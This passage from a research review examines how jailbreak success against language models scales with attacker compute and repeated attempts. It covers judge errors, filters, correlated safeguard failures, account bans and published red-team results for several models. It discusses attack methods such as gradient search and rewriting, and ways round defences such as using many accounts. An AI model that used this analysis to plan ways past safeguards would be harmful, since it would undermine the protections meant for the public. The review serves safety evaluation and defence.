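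| Attack | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 20 | 174 | 400 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 16 | 34 | 39 |
| Stock templates | 8 | 13 | 23 |

The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. Gradient search needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model, so its compute grew somewhat faster than model size. Templates needed only 2.8 times as much, so their compute per parameter fell to about a fifth of its level for the smallest model.

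Some of this contrast comes from how the paper counts compute. Each step of the gradient search runs the target model about 130 times, so a larger target uses more compute per step even if it is no harder to jailbreak. The totals for templates are meant to include a judge of fixed size, so the target's size has less effect on them. The absolute figures are also puzzling, because one call to the judge would take about 32 trillion FLOPs by the paper's formula, more than several of the totals in the table.

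Additional reinforcement learning for safety made Qwen3 4B more resistant to the rewriting attack but less resistant to gradient search. The success rate after ten attack steps fell from 98% to 75% for the rewriting attack and rose from 36% to 67% for gradient search. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used natural-language prompts, while gradient search produces unnatural text.

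Computation is also an incomplete measure of effort. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as a zero-FLOP attack, even though finding them took effort.

### A success curve with a ceiling

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also measured attacks by computation, comparing four families of attack on models from several families and of several sizes. The attacks used optimisation, self-refinement of prompts, selection among samples, and genetic search. The researchers fitted a saturating exponential to the success score of each attack. In its simplest form, this curve is

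score = S × (1 − e^(−C/c))

C is the computation spent, S is the score's ceiling, and c sets how quickly the score approaches that ceiling. If S is 0.8, the score is 0.51 when C equals c, 0.69 when C is 2c, and 0.76 when C is 3c.

Prompt-based attacks tended to be more efficient than optimisation-based ones, and misinformation requests were typically easier than others. Both results concern speed as well as final success, and a single attack success rate (ASR) would combine the two.

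The ceiling is the limit of a fitted curve for a particular attack, model and set of requests. It doesn't prove that the remaining requests are safe, because the search may have stopped improving. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed prompts on a small model and tried them on Qwen3 8B, the success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at about 15%. Continuing the search made little difference because its feedback came from the small model rather than Qwen3 8B.

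A success score also differs from ASR@N. It is an average grade, so, like the harmfulness scores of the pruned models, it doesn't show whether a few answers are fully harmful or many are slightly harmful. ASR@N counts only the requests for which at least one answer passes the judge's threshold. It never falls as N grows, whereas the score of an attacker's current prompt can fall if a change makes the prompt worse.

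The studies of repeated sampling found that p varied widely across requests and that ASR@N rose slowly with no clear ceiling. With independent attempts, ASR@N would follow a saturating exponential if a share S of the requests had the same small p and the rest could never succeed. A formula that fits a search therefore shouldn't be used to extrapolate repeated sampling, or the reverse.

### Attackers and defenders with growing budgets

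Developers can also use computation for defence. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect on both attack and defence, mostly using language models trained as classifiers, such as spam filters. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct label into a wrong one, so the results are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

Attack success rose smoothly with computation. The researchers described it with a power law in the odds, where q is the probability of success and B and a are constants:

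q / (1 − q) = B × C^a

If a is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in computation multiplies the odds by 10. That would raise a success rate of 1% to about 9%, and one of 50% to about 91%. This curve has no ceiling below 100%, unlike the one Wang and colleagues fitted.

The defence was adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and train it on the results. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Howe and colleagues then calculated how much computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate as the defender used more computation for training. On log-log axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size, which favours the attacker. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender would have to quadruple the computation used for training to double the amount the attacker needs.

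The slope compares how fast each side's compute grows, not how much each side uses in total. A defender trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments used more compute for each new input. The slopes also depend on the attack. Models trained to resist attack text at the end of a prompt did not reliably resist it at the beginning, whatever their size.

### Are larger models harder to attack?

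Each step of an attack takes more computation on a larger model, so Howe and colleagues divided the attacker's computation by the amount used to pretrain the model. The models in one family, Pythia, were all pretrained on the same amount of text, so the same fraction of pretraining computation gives the attacker roughly the same number of steps at every size.

When attacks used the same relative amount of computation, larger models were usually harder to attack, and extra computation often helped less against them. But size made little difference to gradient attacks on two rule-based tasks, and on spam detection, extra computation helped another attack more against larger models.

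Larger size protected models least reliably when they had no safety training. On movie reviews, a gradient attack with a fixed number of steps succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On harmful requests, larger Qwen2.5 chat models consistently resisted better. Howe and colleagues attribute this consistency to safety training, because larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training. They suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage as models grow, but this extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tested.

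When a language model writes the attacks, its ability also affects how often they succeed. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target and found that attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. A model that is hard for today's automated attackers to jailbreak may therefore become easier to jailbreak when better attackers are available.

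### More reasoning as a defence

A developer can also use more computation for each answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied both the attacker's resources and how much reasoning two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, did. On tasks with clear rules, such as arithmetic with misleading instructions inserted, more reasoning often brought the attacker's success rate close to zero.

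This did not happen with requests for harmful help. An attacker who kept adjusting the wording often found a version that the model could answer without clearly breaking its policy. More reasoning can help a model apply a rule correctly, but it can't determine what an ambiguous rule forbids. Some of these successes may also depend on the judge's threshold for counting an attack as successful.

The benefit of extra computation at the time of answering also depends on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested models that accept images and had received different amounts of adversarial training, and found that the extra computation helped most in the models that were already robust. The developer has to pay for this computation on every answer, including answers to harmless requests.

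## How well do measured success rates describe deployed systems?

Measured success rates describe deployed systems only loosely. Most come from testing a model without the filters and account checks that surround it in a product. They also include an automated judge's mistakes, which accumulate over thousands of attempts.

### False alarms over many attempts

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of its answers as harmful. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success on a request after N attempts is 1 − 0.999^N.

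| Attempts per request | Reported ASR for a model that never fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

To keep the false ASR@10,000 below 5%, the judge can wrongly flag no more than about five answers in a million. Judges are far less accurate than that on difficult answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on two data sets. The best judge wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless answers in the first set and 3.9% in the second. The second set leaves out refusals, which are easier to classify, so a judge should do better on a model that mostly refuses.

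Missed successes do less damage. If the judge flags a share f of harmless answers and misses a share m of harmful ones, the measured success probability per attempt is

p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

The first term shrinks in proportion to p, but the second stays close to f no matter how safe the model becomes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which describes the methods behind FAR.AI's rankings, gives 2.3% for f and 23.6% for m. If every harmful answer were equally likely to be missed, the misses would only make attackers appear to need about 31% more attempts than they do. But m varied by subject, from 11.4% for cyber attacks to 33% for biology.

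A judge's positive verdicts also become less reliable as models give fewer harmful answers. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, only about one flagged answer in 11 is actually harmful.

Some researchers use several judges to decide whether a jailbreak succeeded. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a jailbreak counted only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. If each judge independently misrated 5% of harmless answers as harmful, about 3 in 100,000 harmless answers would be counted as jailbreaks. But judges can make the same mistakes, and a panel can include a judge that adds nothing. In the study's earlier panel of three, one judge confirmed at least 99% of the answers it was given.

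### A human check of two judges

Biroli labelled 500 answers from the long run on Qwen2.5 3B by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. An answer counted as harmful if it gave any of the requested harmful content, even in degraded form. Biroli left out 37 unclear cases and weighted the rest to represent all four million answers in the run.

| Verdict | Share that Biroli judged harmful |
|---|---|
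| Flagged by the lenient judge (Granite Guardian) | 14% |
| Flagged by the strict judge (the HarmBench classifier) | 79% |
| Flagged by both | 88% |
| Flagged by neither | 3% |

The lenient judge was wrong about six times out of seven. The strict judge was usually right but missed many more harmful answers. Of the harmful answers that at least one judge flagged, the strict judge caught 30% and the lenient judge caught 85%.

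The last row covers about 3.8 million answers that neither judge flagged. If 3% of them were harmful, that is over 100,000 harmful answers, compared with about 29,000 among all the flagged ones. The 3% estimate rests on three harmful answers in a sample of 96, so the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 9%. Even at 1%, most of the harmful answers would be ones that neither judge flagged. Many may have been only slightly harmful, given Biroli's broad definition.

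The audit figures imply that the strict judge wrongly flagged about 0.06% of harmless answers. These mistakes must be concentrated on some requests. If they were spread evenly, almost every request would have a false success within 10,000 attempts, but the judge flagged nothing on five of the 400 requests. Biroli found the same unevenness in the lenient judge. Subtracting the same error rate from every request's success rate would therefore correct too much for some requests and too little for others.

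### What survives a change of judge

The curve had the same general shape under each judge's labels and when both judges had to agree. In all three cases, p was roughly log-normal across requests, which is why Biroli's long-range forecasts held up.

The absolute levels did not survive. On identical answers from the 3B model, the lenient judge flagged 4.4% and the strict judge 0.3%. The comparison between the two main models even reversed:

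| Judge | Median p, Qwen2.5 3B | Median p, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| Strict | 0.15% | 0.23% |
| Both must agree | 0.05% | 0.12% |

On a typical request, the 7B model looks safer than the 3B model under the lenient judge but less safe under the strict one. The comparison also depends on how many attempts the attacker can make, because difficulty varied more across requests for the 7B model, and it had more requests for which none of the 10,000 attempts succeeded.

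Zhang and colleagues found a similar result in *Depth, Not Breadth*. The direction of their main finding, about how two kinds of attack combine, stayed the same under a second judge. But for one combined attack, changing the judge lowered the measured success rate on a Qwen model from 22% to 12% and raised it on a Gemma model from 15% to 25%, again reversing which model appeared more vulnerable. Their repeated attempts have no human labels, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

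### The attack and the list of requests

A fitted curve describes a particular combination of model, attack, judge and test set. Biroli varied only the strength of the random noise in the attack, keeping the model, judge and 100 requests the same. Doubling the noise from its weakest setting raised the median success rate per attempt from 0.1% to 4.5%. Replacing the noise with random changes to the text gave different parameters again, although the shape was still log-normal.

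The choice of requests matters about as much. Biroli repeated the experiment on the 3B model with HarmBench's 200 standard requests. Under the strict judge, 43% of them had no success after 1,950 attempts, whereas the distribution fitted to the AdvBench requests implies only about 17%. Under the lenient judge, typical values of p ranged from about 2% to 7% across HarmBench's subject categories.

A developer can still compare two versions of a model with the same attack, judge and requests.

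### Adding a second safeguard

Commercial systems rarely rely on the model's refusals alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers check what passes through the model and further detection follows.

Suppose a separate filter passes a fraction q of harmful answers and blocks the rest, and that its mistakes are independent of everything else. An attempt then succeeds with probability pq, so the attacker needs about 1/q times as many attempts. With p = 1%:

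| Share of harmful answers that pass the filter | Success per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 1% | 69 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 693 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 6,931 |

If a filter independently passes a fraction q of harmful answers, N attempts against the filtered system succeed on about as much of a test set as qN attempts against the model alone. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 experiments, a filter that passed 1% of harmful answers would have cut the ASR after 10,000 attempts from 78% to about 41%, the rate the unfiltered model reached after 100 attempts. The exponent of the power law would stay the same, because the filter reduces each attempt's chance of success by the same factor for every request.

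### When safeguards fail together

A filter that misses a fraction q of harmful answers multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by 1/q only if the filter's errors are independent of the model's. A filter that misses 1% of harmful answers in a standard test may miss far more of the answers that a particular jailbreak produces, for instance because the same unusual wording causes both the model and the filter to fail. If it misses 30% of those, the attacker needs only about three times as many attempts as without the filter, rather than 100 times as many.

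Failures can also cluster by request. In the filter experiment by Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier, all the successful attempts were on 10 of the 100 requests. If every request had shared the overall success rate of 4.4%, 100 attempts at each would have succeeded at least once on about 99% of them. The filter therefore protected 90 requests better than the overall rate suggests, and the other 10 much worse.

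Developers try to keep their safeguards from making the same mistakes. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. Separate training removes one source of shared mistakes, but both safeguards may still fail on the same borderline requests.

### Detection and account limits

The formulas for repeated attempts assume that the attacker can continue indefinitely. A provider can end the attack by closing the account. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that the provider closes the account after a failed one. The chance of a success before the account closes is

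s / [s + (1 − s) × d]

With s = 0.01% and d = 1%, an attacker has about a 1% chance of succeeding before being detected. Without detection, the same attacker would eventually succeed. The protection depends on how hard it is to return with a new account, since using 100 separate accounts would raise the chance of success to about 63%.

OpenAI sends accounts that cross certain risk thresholds for review and may restrict or ban them. It can also make the model refuse more requests from higher-risk accounts. In that case p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, falls as suspicious attempts accumulate, whereas it rises for the learning attacker in the previous section.

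OpenAI also argues that someone seeking serious biological harm would probably need tailored help over many steps, so one harmful answer would not be enough. If three answers were necessary, and an account had a 1% chance of getting each one before being closed, about one account in a million would get all three. This assumes that the later answers are as hard to get as the first, but a universal jailbreak, once found, would make them much easier.

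### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's system card, published in September 2026, gives refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. These tests used the model without its production safeguards.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
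| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The improvement is large, but smaller than the table's figures imply. OpenAI had attacker models write these prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly, and any new model with different weaknesses would score better. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks.

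For attackers that adapt over several turns, OpenAI plots the share of cases in which the model gives no unsafe help in any of N attempts. This is the attackers' failure rate, 1 − ASR@N. Astra improved on its predecessors on this measure too. The security company Gray Swan ran a related test of prompt injection, in which attackers hide hostile instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

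Fewer results cover models with safeguards in place. SecureBio, an outside tester, found that the protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99%. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks, which the company then addressed. One part of that work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours.

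Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that, without a system prompt, the model gave harmful answers to 5.3% of direct harmful requests in seven languages, compared with 3.1% for the earlier Fable 5. With the instructions used on Anthropic's consumer site, both rates were about 0.5%. These tests did not include the production filters or use jailbreaks. Anthropic deliberately graded the answers strictly, so other judges might pass some of those counted in the 5.3%.

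Outside testers attacked Fable 5.1 with its safeguards:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on cyber tasks. It found no universal jailbreak and got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker obtained useful information on two of 100 dual-use questions and on none of 100 harmful ones.

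Zero successes on 100 harmful questions is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% for the same attacker on similar questions. The 6,500 requests don't support a comparable limit, because the testers chose them based on earlier replies.

The Trajectory Labs result also depends on how success is defined. The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that its policy permitted the requests in all 11, although four of the sessions ended in a working exploit built with outside help. A different judge might have counted those four as successes. Before that review, Anthropic had published a draft severity scale that rated jailbreaks by how much they help an attacker, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to find and use. The statistical models count every success as a 1, regardless of severity.

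### What government testers report

The UK's AI Security Institute mostly measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement, reports that this time increased roughly 40-fold between model generations. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, wrote that it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours, while finding one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

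A 40-fold rise in expert time doesn't mean that p fell 40-fold, because experts learn as they go and spend most of those hours finding a method that works. After that, each further success may be quick.

When the institute tested GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. On OpenAI's fixed cyber prompts, the same model had refused 57% of the time even without its filters. A moderate refusal rate on a fixed list of prompts does not guarantee that a model will withstand an expert who keeps searching for a jailbreak.

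### Which forecasts have faced a frontier model?

The statistical forecasts have mostly been tested on older or smaller models than the ones in these reports.

| Forecast | Models in the test |
|---|---|
| Power law in the number of attempts (Hughes and colleagues) | Commercial models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and open models |
| Anchored Beta rule (Feng and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini |
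| Barrier model up to 10,000 attempts (Biroli) | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B |
| Worst prompt in a deployment (Jones and colleagues) | Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models |
| Misbehaviour rates from simulated traffic (Williams and colleagues) | OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 |

Only the last of these compared its predictions with a live product, and it covered fairly common misbehaviour in ordinary conversations. None of the jailbreak forecasts in the table was tested on a 2026 frontier model with its full safeguards.

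Outsiders would find such a test difficult. Biroli cites computing cost and the terms of service of commercial models, and account bans would also cut off a run of 10,000 attempts. A laboratory has neither problem. OpenAI already measures how often its models resist attack over n attempts, so it could fit each formula to the results for small n and check the forecast against the results for larger n.
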